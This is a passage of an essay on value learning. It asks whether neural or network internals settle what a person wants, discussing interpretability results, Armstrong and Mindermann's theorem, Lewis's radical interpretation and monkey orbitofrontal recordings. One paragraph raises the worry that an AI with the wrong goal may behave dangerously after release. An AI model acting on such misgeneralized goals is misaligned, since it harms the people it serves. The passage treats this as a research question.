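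The researchers first looked for circuits, or parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own, and found 85. They then tried to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates such as AND and OR. They found 45,543 readings that fit perfectly, an average of 535.8 per circuit. They also started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that might carry out the intermediate steps. To test a candidate, they replaced those neurons' activity with activity from a different input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm.

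As the networks' inner layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one reading, and choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow them to one.

These numbers probably exaggerate the problem for brains. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two conflicting explanations, which matters to an engineer but may not matter to someone who wants to know what Anna values. Their circuit test also checks whether part of a network could do the job alone, whereas Chalmers and Ku want a description of how the whole system works. Méloux and colleagues suggest that it might help to require an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. Training a network on several tasks at once also reduced the number of explanations, though not beyond four tasks, and brains perform far more than four. But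 a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone, so the problem isn't confined to the tiniest networks.

### A perfect match with a network that knows nothing

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked how much depends on the map between a network and an algorithm. Engineers test such maps by *causal abstraction*, which requires that interventions on the network have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm. This is close to Chalmers's demand that a mapping also hold in circumstances that don't arise. Researchers nearly always use linear maps, which compute each variable of the algorithm as a weighted sum of neural activity, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require maps to be linear.

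Sutter and colleagues proved that if maps can be arbitrarily complicated, any network matches any algorithm for the task it performs. The proof makes five assumptions: the possible inputs form a list, no layer loses information about the input, every layer can lead to every output, the network has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps, and the network solves the task. The second assumption makes the result very similar to Chalmers's example of the machine with a memory. If each layer preserves the whole input, a complicated enough map can compute from it whatever the algorithm would have computed, so the network appears to have done the computation that the map did.

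They also showed that ordinary training methods can find such maps. Their test used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a language model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm determines the order of the names and picks the right one. With flexible maps, the algorithm matched the language models perfectly even before training, when the models had random connections and couldn't do the task. With linear maps, only the fully trained model came close to a perfect match.

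So the linear maps detected something the model had learned, while the flexible maps supplied the answer themselves. Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler maps became sufficient as training went on, which supports Ku's decision to count the map's length against an algorithm. But they know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be allowed to be. Researchers who set a strict limit may miss information that a network uses, and those who set a loose one may find algorithms that aren't there.

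Researchers disagree about how often the limit matters. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had found a non-linear causal variable in a large pretrained language model, although small networks that repeat sequences do have them. Neuroscientists also use linear maps to compare brains with computer models, and some think these maps are too permissive while others find them too restrictive.

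One practical safeguard is to try the same method on something that can't have the algorithm. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "significant" brain activity because they had deliberately left out a standard statistical correction. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe many similar results from random networks. They recommend treating any explanation as an uncertain estimate and testing it against specific alternatives. Trying the method on a random network would catch the flexible maps, since they work equally well on untrained models. It would not help an analyst choose between two algorithms that both fit the trained model and fail on the random one.

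### How far a complete account has got

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break neural networks into understandable components and explain how those components produce behavior. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) announced that the team had moved away from this goal toward work that can improve safety within about 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, and translating a model's internal activity into text was turning out to be easier. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Even *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which defends the original goal, concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of whether an explanation is complete.

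Researchers may have failed to find one complete explanation only because the networks are large and the methods young, so the failure isn't evidence that there are many. Some researchers have become more optimistic. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes as a working hypothesis that most individual neurons are understandable. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network, were easy to interpret, but with ordinary improvements to the design, 99 to 100 percent are. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that individual neurons in language models usually detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but less well than classifiers trained for the purpose.

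If neurons are the right units, Chalmers's argument is stronger. His requirement that each part of an algorithm have its own region would then be reasonable for these networks, and it would exclude maps that mix the activity of an entire layer. But understanding every neuron still wouldn't determine which larger algorithm the neurons together implement, just as someone can understand every gate in the XOR network and group the gates in more than one way. Biological neurons may also be much harder to interpret than artificial ones.

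### When different descriptions agree about values

An AI that wanted to serve Anna might not need to know which algorithm her brain runs, because different algorithms can give the same result. For example, one description might say that Anna ranks dishes by taste and then crosses out the unacceptable ones, while another says that she crosses those out first and ranks the rest. If both describe her brain equally well, the AI can serve the same dinner under either. A cautious AI could keep all the descriptions that score well and act only on the values they share, or it could weight the descriptions by probability, as Oesterheld's rule allows.

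Cases are difficult when accurate descriptions of Anna's brain imply different preferences. Suppose the smell of a grill makes her order beef most evenings. At a coarse grain, she is one agent who likes beef more than lentils. At a finer grain, her brain might contain a habit that produces the order whenever she smells the grill and a planning system that ranks lentils higher but usually acts too late. Both descriptions could meet Chalmers's conditions, since both could correctly predict what she would do if the kitchen had no grill. Chalmers could assign different preferences to the two automata, but both describe the same person, and the AI has to choose a meal for her.

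We can't tell from the results on artificial networks how common such cases are, because an XOR network has no preferences for its descriptions to disagree about, and nobody has counted the descriptions that fit a brain. The counts also leave out an ambiguity that would matter a great deal for Anna. Méloux and colleagues treated two readings as the same if they differed only in swapping 0 and 1, which is sensible for logic gates. Swapping Anna's likes and dislikes in the same way would produce Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, treats this ambiguity as a problem in its own right, because the state of a machine doesn't usually determine what its values are about.

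## Does looking inside the brain settle what a person values?

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about an observer who knows everything Anna would do but nothing about how her brain produces it. This observer cannot tell apart two people with the same policy. But the two might have quite different thoughts before placing the same order, and a causal model of their brains would show the difference.

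Armstrong himself thinks this evidence can help. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, he looks for ways to identify the models people use to judge their own situations. An observer could treat regret as a sign that events didn't match someone's model, or could trust what people say when they have little reason to lie, such as when they answer an impersonal computer in private. Reading the model directly from the brain can distinguish two people who behave identically, which neither of these methods can do because both rely on behavior.

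### Two poker players who make the same bet

Armstrong illustrates this with a hand of poker. Alice has four tens and can lose only if Bob holds the two specific cards that would give him a straight flush. Bob has raised the stakes and looks confident. Alice can call, which means they both show their cards, or fold and let him win. She may want the money, or she may want Bob and think he'll be more receptive to her advances if he wins.

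| | Alice wants the money | Alice wants Bob |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks she has the better hand | Call | Fold |
| She thinks Bob has the better hand | Fold | Call |

If Alice calls, she might want the money and expect to win, or she might be attracted to her opponent and expect to lose, which is what she wants. Asking her may not help, since people often lie about both poker and attraction.

Armstrong then writes out an algorithm that Alice might be running. She estimates her chance of winning as

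*P* = *a* × *h*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *h*₂

and calls if *P* is greater than 0.55. Here *h*₁ is her chance of winning if Bob's cards are random, *h*₂ is her chance judging by how Bob is acting, and *a* is how much she relies on *h*₁. Suppose *h*₁ is 0.99 and *h*₂ is 0.2. If *a* is 1, *P* is 0.99 and she calls. If *a* is 0, *P* is 0.2 and she folds.

If "greater than" is replaced with "less than", Alice calls when she expects to lose. With *a* set to 0, this Alice calls, just as the original does with *a* set to 1, but she is trying to lose to Bob rather than win the money. Bob can't tell which Alice he is facing, but apparently someone who could read her algorithm could.

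These two Alices would behave differently in other hands of poker. If Bob looked nervous and *h*₂ rose to 0.9, the admirer would fold and the money-lover would still call. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong accepts that we could usually tell them apart by watching how Alice responds to Bob's flirting or hearing what she confesses to her friends. The theorem requires an odder Alice, who wants Bob but acts in every situation exactly as a money-lover would. Armstrong thinks such an agent could exist but wouldn't fit our idea of a human being.

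The algorithm is also harder to interpret than it looks, because the analyst named its quantities. *h*₁ rises with the strength of Alice's cards, so it is hard to interpret as anything else. But *h*₂ depends only on how confident Bob looks. If Alice thinks Bob looks confident when he is bluffing, a low *h*₂ means she expects to win, and folding because of it means losing on purpose.

Armstrong suggests evidence that would support the original reading. The value of *h*₂ for a given expression of Bob's might fall whenever he turns out to have had a good hand when he made it. Or *h*₂ might also depend on Alice's own cards and rise when they are better. Either pattern is what we would expect if *h*₂ were an estimate of her chances.

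Someone who fails to learn a game doesn't necessarily want to lose it. In Codenames, one player gives a one-word clue and a partner guesses which word on the table it refers to. Bob says "Aquatic", meaning "Dolphin", but Alice's model of his associations is so bad that she picks "New York", which is on the coast. Her model also gets worse with every round. An analyst looking only at this component might conclude that it is a model of what Bob *doesn't* mean, and that Alice is sabotaging the game. But if it is part of a much larger model of Bob that becomes active whenever she sees him or thinks about him, Armstrong thinks we could say that she is trying to understand Bob and failing.

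In these examples, the internal evidence mostly concerns what Alice believes. An analyst can compare her estimates with the cards, but has nothing comparable to check her desires against. Suppose *h*₂ is her estimate of her chances, and she calls when it is high. To conclude that she wants to win, the analyst must also assume that she generally does what she thinks will get her what she wants. Without that assumption, someone could still insist that she wants to lose, knows how to lose, and always does the opposite.

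### Labels of better and worse

People often build partial models of real or imagined situations and label some of the actions or outcomes in them as better or worse than others. In the discussion of *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong proposes calling such a model, together with its label, a *proto-preference*. If Anna pictures herself ordering dog and recoils, the imagined scene and the label "bad" make up a proto-preference. If she pictures herself as a more consistent person and likes what she sees, that is also a proto-preference, but about her own values.

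This definition avoids the theorem because two people with the same policy can have different labels. But Armstrong acknowledges that treating these labels, once reconciled with one another, as a person's actual preferences is a normative assumption. Even if the brain contains the labels, no fact about the brain establishes that an AI should serve them.

Armstrong gave the definition after a commenter objected to his post. He had argued there that learning human values was "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", because people already agree fairly well in their judgments of one another. Nearly everyone can recognize anger, for example, and knows that drunk people are less rational. He thought an AI could extract the assumptions behind these judgments and use them to infer anyone's values. The commenter replied that this was no easier than extracting the values themselves, because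 an algorithm for judging other people is also in a brain, so the same impossibility result applies to it. And if Armstrong is wrong about someone's values, an AI that copies his way of judging will copy the mistake.

Armstrong agreed that it was no easier but denied that either task was hopeless, and suggested looking for proto-preferences. The commenter found this usefully specific but still saw a problem in deciding which models and labels in a brain are the person's own. A person who thinks about somebody else runs something like a small copy of that person, with its own models and labels.

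Suppose Anna imagines bringing a steak to her vegetarian sister's table. Her brain labels the scene "disgusting", but the disgust is her sister's. The analyst can't ignore labels that Anna attributes to other people, because this one leads her to bring lentils instead. To test whether the label depends on her sister, the analyst could change Anna's beliefs about her sister's tastes in a causal model and see whether the label disappears. But Anna may also care about her sister's comfort for its own sake, so the analyst would still have to separate her sister's disgust from Anna's own concern for her.

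The commenter also worried that people's models suit their own position and knowledge. For example, an AI that copied Anna's models would inherit her mistakes about engineering. Armstrong replied with the example of the proto-preference "if someone is drowning, I should help them". An AI first needs to work out what "someone", "drowning" and "help" refer to, and the central cases are much clearer than the borderline ones. It could then help the person save the swimmer or, failing that, rescue the swimmer in a way the person had never thought of. This works well for drowning, where people mostly agree on what counts as a rescue, but less well for a label like "natural", since new technology may leave no clear central case.

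They also discussed reflexes, which the commenter thought might or might not embody values. Armstrong thought they don't, but that people's attitudes to their own reflexes do. Despite these doubts, the commenter called this the most promising approach to value learning so far.

### What Ku's criteria exclude

Ku's program also looks inside the brain, but it selects a complete decision algorithm instead of collecting labels. The useless accounts of behavior that Armstrong and Mindermann describe are a good test of its criteria. Suppose the reasonable account of Anna implies that she makes the best choice 95 percent of the time.

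| Rival account of Anna | What counts against it |
|---|---|
| She wants nothing and simply follows her policy | Ambition |
| She wants to do whatever she does | Compression of the brain's inner workings |
| She wants to avoid whatever she does | Instrumental rationality, and compression |
| She wants the reverse of what the reasonable account says | Instrumental rationality |

If Anna wants nothing, she is perfectly rational, because every choice is optimal when all outcomes are worth the same to her. Her credences can also be coherent. Ambition excludes this account of her because her desires would explain none of her behavior.

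Compression can rule out an account that charity can't, on which Anna wants to do whatever she does. Her brain seems to compare dishes, recall how they taste and form expectations about the kitchen before she orders. The account leaves out these steps and calculates what she wants from what she will do, whereas in the brain the evaluation comes before the action and helps cause it. An algorithm that included those steps should compress the brain's causal transition function better.

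The reversed account is the hardest to exclude. If Ku's implementation map translates a brain state as "beef is worth 10", another map can translate it as "beef is worth −10". Running the brain and then translating still gives the same result as translating and then running the algorithm, as long as the algorithm now picks the lowest number wherever it used to pick the highest. The reversal adds only a few symbols and leaves Anna's credences unchanged, so compression and coherence hardly help to exclude it. Only instrumental rationality does, because on the reversed account Anna makes the worst available choice 95 percent of the time.

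A different reversal satisfies even that criterion. Suppose Alice expects to win at poker and wants to win, and we swap "winning" and "losing" in both her beliefs and her desires. On this reading she expects and wants to lose, so calling is still the rational choice, and her credences still obey the laws of probability. But when Bob turns over worthless cards, she becomes certain that she has lost. This is an odd conclusion to draw from his cards, but probability theory alone doesn't forbid it. To rule it out, the analyst has to assume that people usually draw sensible conclusions from what they see, or else have a separate theory of what their thoughts are about.

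Looking inside the brain rules out some bad accounts of a person's values that observing behavior can't, but not all of them. Even a complete recording of Anna's neurons fits the reversed account, so Ku's requirement of instrumental rationality is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

### Lewis's interpreter

Ku could accept this and reply that the requirement is part of what "want" means. David Lewis gave the best-known version of that reply. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), he imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the charges of the particles in his body and how each part of him depends causally on the others. The interpreter has to work out from these facts what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Lewis wanted to know how, and how far, the physical facts *determine* the mental ones,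 rather than how anyone could find this out in practice. Ku's program, with its complete causal model and unlimited computation, is close to an attempt to write Lewis's interpreter in code.

Lewis gives six principles that a good interpretation should satisfy. One of these, the Rationalization Principle, is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, his beliefs and desires should make raising it a good idea, and ideally raising it should have the highest expected utility of anything he could have done. This is very similar to Ku's instrumental rationality.

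Lewis's Principle of Charity goes further, requiring the interpreter to attribute to Karl the beliefs and desires he ought to have given his circumstances, judged by the interpreter's own standards. If Karl has seen misleading evidence that would have fooled the interpreter too, the interpreter should attribute the resulting error to him. Karl's desires should be roughly what the interpreter's basic values would produce in someone with Karl's beliefs, with allowance for tastes he may have acquired through upbringing, such as a liking for raw eel.

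Ku uses the word "charity" mostly for coherence and rationality, which is a weaker requirement than Lewis's principle. Ku comes closer to Lewis when discussing consciousness, arguing that we need a compelling reason to interpret people as nearly always speaking falsely when another reading would make them often right. If a man hurts people, Ku's criteria allow him to be efficiently cruel, while Lewis's principle gives the interpreter some reason to prefer an account on which he means well and badly misjudges how much pain he causes. An AI that used Lewis's principle would read its builders' morality into everyone else. Lewis anticipated the complaint that the standard is only our opinion, and answered, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?"

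For Lewis, such principles come from common sense and partly define belief and desire, so nothing counts as Karl's desires unless it more or less conforms to them. This convincingly answers the reversed account of Anna. Someone who says that Anna wants to avoid beef, knows how to avoid it, and orders it anyway on 95 evenings out of 100, without conflict or regret, seems to be misusing the word "wants".

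But the phrase "more or less" doesn't determine whether Anna's fear of flying is one of her desires or interferes with them, or how much irrationality to accept in exchange for a simpler account. And even a correct definition of desire wouldn't establish that anyone should satisfy Anna's desires, or even just the ones that meet her higher-order standards. So charity does include normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, but some are much more controversial than others, and almost everyone would accept the one that rules out the reversed Anna.

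Lewis later changed his mind about how much the facts inside one person can settle. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) describes a model of mass-produced pocket calculator in which a certain hardware state means that the number 6099241494 is in register 17, because of what that state causes. One calculator has a factory defect that prevents the state from having its usual effects. Lewis thinks that this calculator, when it is in that state, still has 6099241494 in register 17, though someone who examined only that machine would have no reason to think so.

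Lewis draws the same conclusion about Karl. The right interpretation is the one that works best for Karl's kind overall, so he might desire fame even if the best account of him in isolation doesn't mention it. Ku's program matches each brain with its own algorithm, so it could miss such a desire. Suppose that after a brain injury, the state that is usually Anna's liking for beef made her push the plate away. The program might classify her as disliking beef, whereas Lewis could say that she likes it and that something has gone wrong.

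This also gives a partial answer to Chappell, who doubted that anything about a brain makes one of its outputs an error. Other human brains can provide a standard for judging a brain, even though it has no manufacturer to set one. But they can't expose a flaw that everyone shares, and Lewis admits it may be unclear which group counts as Karl's kind. Anna's kind might be all humans, or only those who grew up as she did.

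Lewis also allows that several interpretations might tie for best. Where they conflict, Karl has no determinate attitudes. Other philosophers expected such ties in every case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* associates W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson with the thesis that there can never be one uniquely correct way to determine what someone means and believes.

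### A better explanation for whom?

Dennett's intentional stance relies less on what is inside the head. It is one of three ways he describes to predict what a system will do. Someone can predict what an alarm clock will do from the physics of its parts, or by assuming that it will work as designed and ring when it is set to. The intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent. On Dennett's view, a system that this strategy predicts reliably and in detail is a believer in the full sense, and if two interpretations are equally good, there needn't be any deeper fact about which is true.

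Rohin Shah, commenting on *Grokking the intentional stance*, objected that this leaves out *why* the strategy works. He was thinking of arguments that an AI may behave in dangerous new ways after its release because it has the wrong goal. If having a goal just means being predictable in this way, then the goal doesn't explain the new behavior. Likewise, attributing a horror of eating dogs to Anna predicts that she will walk out of a restaurant she has never visited, but on this view it doesn't explain why. An analyst who had found the models and labels that produce her horror would have a much stronger reason to trust the prediction than one who had only a record of her past walkouts.

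In the discussion of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, a commenter argued that even a complete description of a brain may leave out what its owner wants. A thermostat contains a metal spring that opens or closes a switch, but whether its goal is to warm or cool the room depends on whether the switch is connected to a heater or an air conditioner. Similarly, a superintelligence that first met humans with electrodes in their pleasure centers might conclude that they value certain brain states. If it first met them in their ancestral environment, it might conclude that they value nutritious food and healthy babies, even though their brains would be much the same.

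Ku answered that the simplest minds refer only to their own sensory states. A brain refers to outside things, Ku said, when attributing thoughts about those things to it better explains how it works. This may deal with the thermostat, which has no thoughts about rooms. But the answer relies on one explanation being better than another. The commenter asked for whom the explanation would be better, since Laplace's demon could predict everything from physics.

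The level at which an AI describes a person's values can change what it would do. A critic of Armstrong's work pointed out that someone who wants to stay healthy has a fairly abstract idea in mind, well above the level of cells and organs. With today's medicine, an AI that aimed at "health" might act much like one that aimed to keep the person's organs matching a detailed description. Once machines could replace organs, the first AI might recommend the replacement and the second would refuse. Both descriptions fit the person's present wishes. An AI that aimed only at accurate prediction would tend to choose the lower-level description because it contains more information.

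The commenter wanted the demon to describe people by their own standards. But the demon would have to interpret Anna's brain to discover her standards, and it would need some standards to do that. Lewis's interpreter avoids this regress by starting from the common sense it shares with Karl. The demon doesn't share it, so its builders would have to provide a starting point. They could let Anna's standards correct that starting point later, but the demon's interpretation of her standards would still depend on it.

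### Armstrong's middle course

In 2019 Armstrong set out a research agenda that falls between his impossibility result and Ku's complete definition. He starts from the labels in people's mental models and tries to combine them into a utility function for one person at one time. He aims for an adequate result rather than an elegant one, because pursuing elegance might sacrifice some of what people care about. He estimated that the approach had at least a 10 percent chance of leading to safe AI.

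One difficulty is that most of Anna's preferences aren't already in her brain. At any moment she has perhaps one model in mind and a few in the background. Armstrong would therefore include the models she would form if someone asked her a question, but questions can also create preferences. A skilled interviewer might argue her into almost anything. Armstrong therefore limits the questions to what he calls *one-step hypotheticals*, which prompt a single judgment and disturb her thinking as little as possible. Asking whether she would mind eating a cow that had died of old age might count, but an hour of leading questions about it wouldn't.

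Each preference also has a weight, and contradictory preferences are added together. Suppose Anna prefers beef for its taste with a weight of 5, and prefers lentils for the sake of the cattle with a weight of 3. Beef wins by 2. Her wish to treat like cases alike can change these weights, but it doesn't overrule either preference. If it raises the weight of her concern for cattle by 80 percent, to 5.4, lentils win by 0.4. If it raises that weight by only 50 percent, to 4.5, beef still wins. Armstrong is very reluctant to discard a proto-preference, even one that goes against Anna's higher-order values. He would rather keep it at a very low weight, since he doesn't know where discarding preferences would end.

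This protects Anna if the theory is wrong about which of her values are distortions. It also means that a spiteful wish she has completely repudiated still counts a little. The method depends on many choices, such as how to compare weights and how far to discount her judgments about extreme situations. Armstrong hopes that most reasonable choices will lead to acceptable results, partly because the synthesis includes broad preferences such as not wanting everyone to die.

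One reader of the agenda valued the existence of happy conscious experiences but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one. The reader couldn't see how machine learning would extend this preference to every possible universe. Armstrong agreed that current methods couldn't do this, and thought the problem belonged to an earlier stage, when the AI works out what people's concepts refer to.

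Another reader argued that once someone has chosen a way of modeling humans and a procedure for learning their values, there are no further "actual preferences" for the AI to check its answer against. Armstrong said this was one reason he spoke of *synthesizing* a person's utility function instead of learning it. He still wanted some protection against a synthesis that went badly wrong, and part of it would come from people's fears about the result as a whole, such as the fear of a world that looks wonderful and is secretly terrible. These fears don't fit easily into his scheme of weighted labels, so the designers would have to take them into account when deciding how the synthesis should work.

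## Does the brain contain a utility function?

Armstrong expects to have to assemble a person's utility function from many partial judgments, and Ku's program assigns one to a brain as part of the best overall description of that brain. Many neuroscientists think the brain itself computes something like a utility function. In their experiments, a monkey chooses between drinks while an electrode records single neurons, and some of them fire faster the more the monkey values a drink. If Anna had neurons like these for every outcome, an analyst might be able to read her utilities directly.

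But neurons could track value during one task even if the brain makes most of its choices in some other way. And even if a single variable did drive all of Anna's choices, we would need separate evidence that it matches what she would value on reflection.

### Measuring value in drops of juice

The idea of subjective value goes back to a puzzle about gambling. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $1 if that happens on the first toss, $2 if on the second, $4 if on the third, and so on. Each possible ending adds 50 cents to the expected winnings, so the expected winnings are infinite, but people won't pay even $10 to play. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli explained this by proposing that people care about the subjective value of money, which grows more slowly as the sum increases.

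Economists usually treat such values as a convenient description. Milton Friedman compared people to a billiards player who makes excellent shots as if he knew geometry. Neuroeconomists, who study how the brain makes economic choices, have mostly taken the values more literally. According to their *common-currency hypothesis*, the brain gives each option a value on a single scale and then compares the values. *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Hayden and Niv, 2021) defines value as a single number that applies to goods of any type, such as food, water and free time. These numbers are cardinal, meaning that their sizes matter as well as their order.

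Nobody can measure such a number directly, so experimenters infer it from trade-offs. *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) gives the example of a customer who is indifferent between one scoop of chocolate ice cream and two of vanilla. If value is proportional to quantity, chocolate is worth twice as much to this customer as vanilla.

With monkeys, the experimenter offers different amounts of two juices, A and B, over several hundred trials. The monkey prefers A when the amounts are equal but will switch for enough B. The experimenter then fits a curve to its choices:

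*P*(choose B) = Φ(*a*₀ + *a*₁ log(*q*B/*q*A)),

where *q*A and *q*B are the quantities on offer and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The monkey is indifferent when the expression in the outer brackets is zero, which happens when *q*B/*q*A equals ρ = exp(−*a*₀/*a*₁). This ratio is the relative value of the juices. For example, if *a*₀ is −5.49 and *a*₁ is 5, then ρ is 3. The monkey takes two drops of B over one of A about 2 percent of the time, three drops half the time, and four drops 92 percent of the time. A larger *a*₁ would make the switch more abrupt.

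Fitting the curve treats the monkey's inconsistent choices as random noise. If it systematically misjudged large quantities of B, the experimenter would count the mistake as part of the monkey's tastes. So the experimenter, like Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, needs an assumption about how choices reflect wants.

### Neurons that follow the trade-off

In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported recording neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, while monkeys made choices of this kind. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai later wrote that these neurons fell into three groups. Suppose ρ is 3 and the monkey chooses two drops of A, worth six drops of B, over five drops of B.

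| Type of neuron | What its activity tracks | In this trial |
|---|---|---|
| Offer value | The value of one particular juice on offer | 6 for A cells, 5 for B cells |
| Chosen value | The value of whichever juice the monkey picks | 6 |
| Chosen juice | Which juice the monkey picks | A |

Chosen value cells are the most suggestive, because they should respond equally to one drop of A and three drops of B, which differ in both taste and volume. The researchers also tested many other variables. *Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs* reports that total value and the difference between the two values explained very little more of the activity, and that several later experiments replicated the result. The value signals also didn't depend on which side of the screen a juice was on or which way the monkey had to move its eyes to choose it.

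*Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex* tested 424 neurons in monkeys choosing between bundles of two drinks, such as some blackcurrant juice with some water. During the task, 272 of the neurons changed their activity, and 98 of these tracked chosen value, which is 36 percent of the active neurons and 23 percent of all those tested. The responses of these 98 neurons followed the monkeys' own trade-offs between the drinks.

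Padoa-Schioppa and Cai review evidence that the activity of neurons in the region also depends on probability, delay and physical effort. One experiment found neurons that reflected how much juice male monkeys would give up to look at pictures of females. In people, brain imaging has found activity related to value during choices about food, money and electric shocks, and during hypothetical moral choices that involved weighing the number of lives at risk against the chance of a successful rescue.

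These neurons can track the values of different goods in different choices. Xie and Padoa-Schioppa recorded 718 neurons while monkeys chose between one pair of juices and then between a different pair. Some neurons that had tracked the value of a juice in the first pair went on to track the value of a juice in the second. An analyst therefore couldn't expect any one of Anna's neurons to always track the value of beef, and would need to know which choice she was facing when the neuron fired.

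### Changing choices with an electrode

A neuron can track value without influencing the choice, just as a speedometer tracks a car's speed without moving the car. *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices* (Ballesta, Shi and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the values encoded in this region influence choices by electrically stimulating it while monkeys chose.

In one experiment, two monkeys saw the offers one after the other. On about half the trials, the researchers passed a current through the region while one of the offers was on the screen.

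| Current | During the first offer | During the second offer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 microamps or more | More choices of the second offer | More choices of the first offer, and more erratic choices |
| 50 microamps | A weaker shift toward the second | A weaker shift toward the first |
| 25 microamps | No clear shift | No clear shift |

The strong current seems to have disrupted the valuation of whichever juice the monkey was looking at, making the monkey more likely to choose the other. Choices became more erratic only when the current came during the second offer, when the monkey could compare the two.

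This experiment shows that the region matters for choice, but disrupting attention might have similar effects. The other experiment is more convincing because it tested a specific and rather odd prediction. The prediction depends on *range adaptation*, the tendency of a neuron to spread its firing rates over whatever range of values is currently on offer. Suppose a neuron can fire between 0 and 20 times a second. If offers of A range in value from 0 to 12, then one extra spike per second in an A cell represents 0.6 more value. If offers of B range only from 0 to 6, one extra spike per second in a B cell represents 0.3 more.

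The A and B cells are mixed together, so a weak current should affect both groups equally and yet add more value to the juice with the larger range. Ballesta and colleagues derived the expected change in relative value:

δρ = (δ*r*/Δ*r*) × (Δ*V*A − Δ*V*B)/*u*B.

Here δ*r* is the increase in firing rate, Δ*r* is the neurons' full range of firing rates, Δ*V*A and Δ*V*B are the ranges of value on offer, and *u*B is the value of one unit of B. In the example, the change is (1/20) × (12 − 6)/1 = 0.3. A drop of A that was worth 3 drops of B would therefore be worth 3.3 during stimulation.

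The researchers ran 97 sessions with two monkeys, using a current of 50 microamps while both juices were on the screen. As they had predicted, choices tended to shift toward the juice with the larger range. In 33 cases they ran two sessions in a row with the same juices and the electrode in the same place, changing only the quantities. The shift usually changed as predicted, so neither the flavors nor the electrode's position can explain it. The monkeys also responded faster under stimulation, as they normally do when the juice they choose is worth more.

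This is good evidence that value signals influence choices between juices, but the effect was not large. Across sessions, the correlation between the shift and the difference in ranges was at least 0.34, and a correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12 percent of the variation. Some of the rest is probably noise, because the current would not have been equally effective in every session. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022) also found that weak stimulation could disrupt the comparison of values without changing the values of the offers.

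Experiments on rodents are less consistent. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, temporarily shut down the inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex in rats without affecting their choices, and had earlier found the same for the outer part. Their method disrupted the rats' behavior in a different task, so the method was working. But *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* found that shutting down the region did disrupt choices between juices, and Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, found that rats needed part of it for their economic task. The rodent region may not correspond closely to the primate one. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai note that different groups of neurons in rodents respond to the amount of food and to the delay before it arrives,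 so the region doesn't seem to combine the two into one value.

For people, the causal evidence comes mainly from brain damage. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai cite a study in which patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex chose between combinations of foods. The patients were more likely than healthy people to choose A over B, B over C, and then C over A. No utility function can represent such a cycle, because A would need a higher number than itself. This suggests that the region helps keep people's choices consistent. But the same review reports that monkeys with damage to the central part of the region keep their basic food preferences, so some preferences must come from elsewhere in the brain.

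### Why a firing rate makes a poor utility

Range adaptation helped Ballesta and colleagues test their theory, but it makes utilities harder to read from neurons. Doubling all of Anna's utilities changes nothing, but range adaptation rescales each good separately. With the ranges in the example, 15 spikes per second represents a value of 9 in an A cell and 4.5 in a B cell.

*Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that monkeys' preferences stay the same when the range of offers changes, so some later stage of the decision must correct for the neurons' adaptation. Without that correction, a brain that chose the juice whose neurons fired faster would sometimes pick the worse offer. Suppose a monkey is offered A worth 6 and B worth 4, and the A cells fire 10 times a second while the B cells fire about 13 times. The monkey would then choose B.

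The firing rate therefore carries information about cardinal value only for someone who also knows the recent range of offers. That range keeps changing, and full adaptation seems to take at least 10 to 20 trials. In the first few trials after a change, the same firing rate would correspond to a different value than it did before the change or will after full adaptation. Ku's implementation map could in principle account for this, because it translates the state of the whole brain instead of the activity of one neuron. But the map would be longer, and its length counts against the algorithm under the compression criterion.

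Range adaptation also rules out comparing different people's utilities by treating their neurons' top firing rate as the same amount of value. Even if neurons in Anna's brain and her sister's have about the same top rate, that rate may represent only the best option each woman has recently been offered. If Anna has been choosing between banquets and her sister between scraps, their neurons could be equally active.

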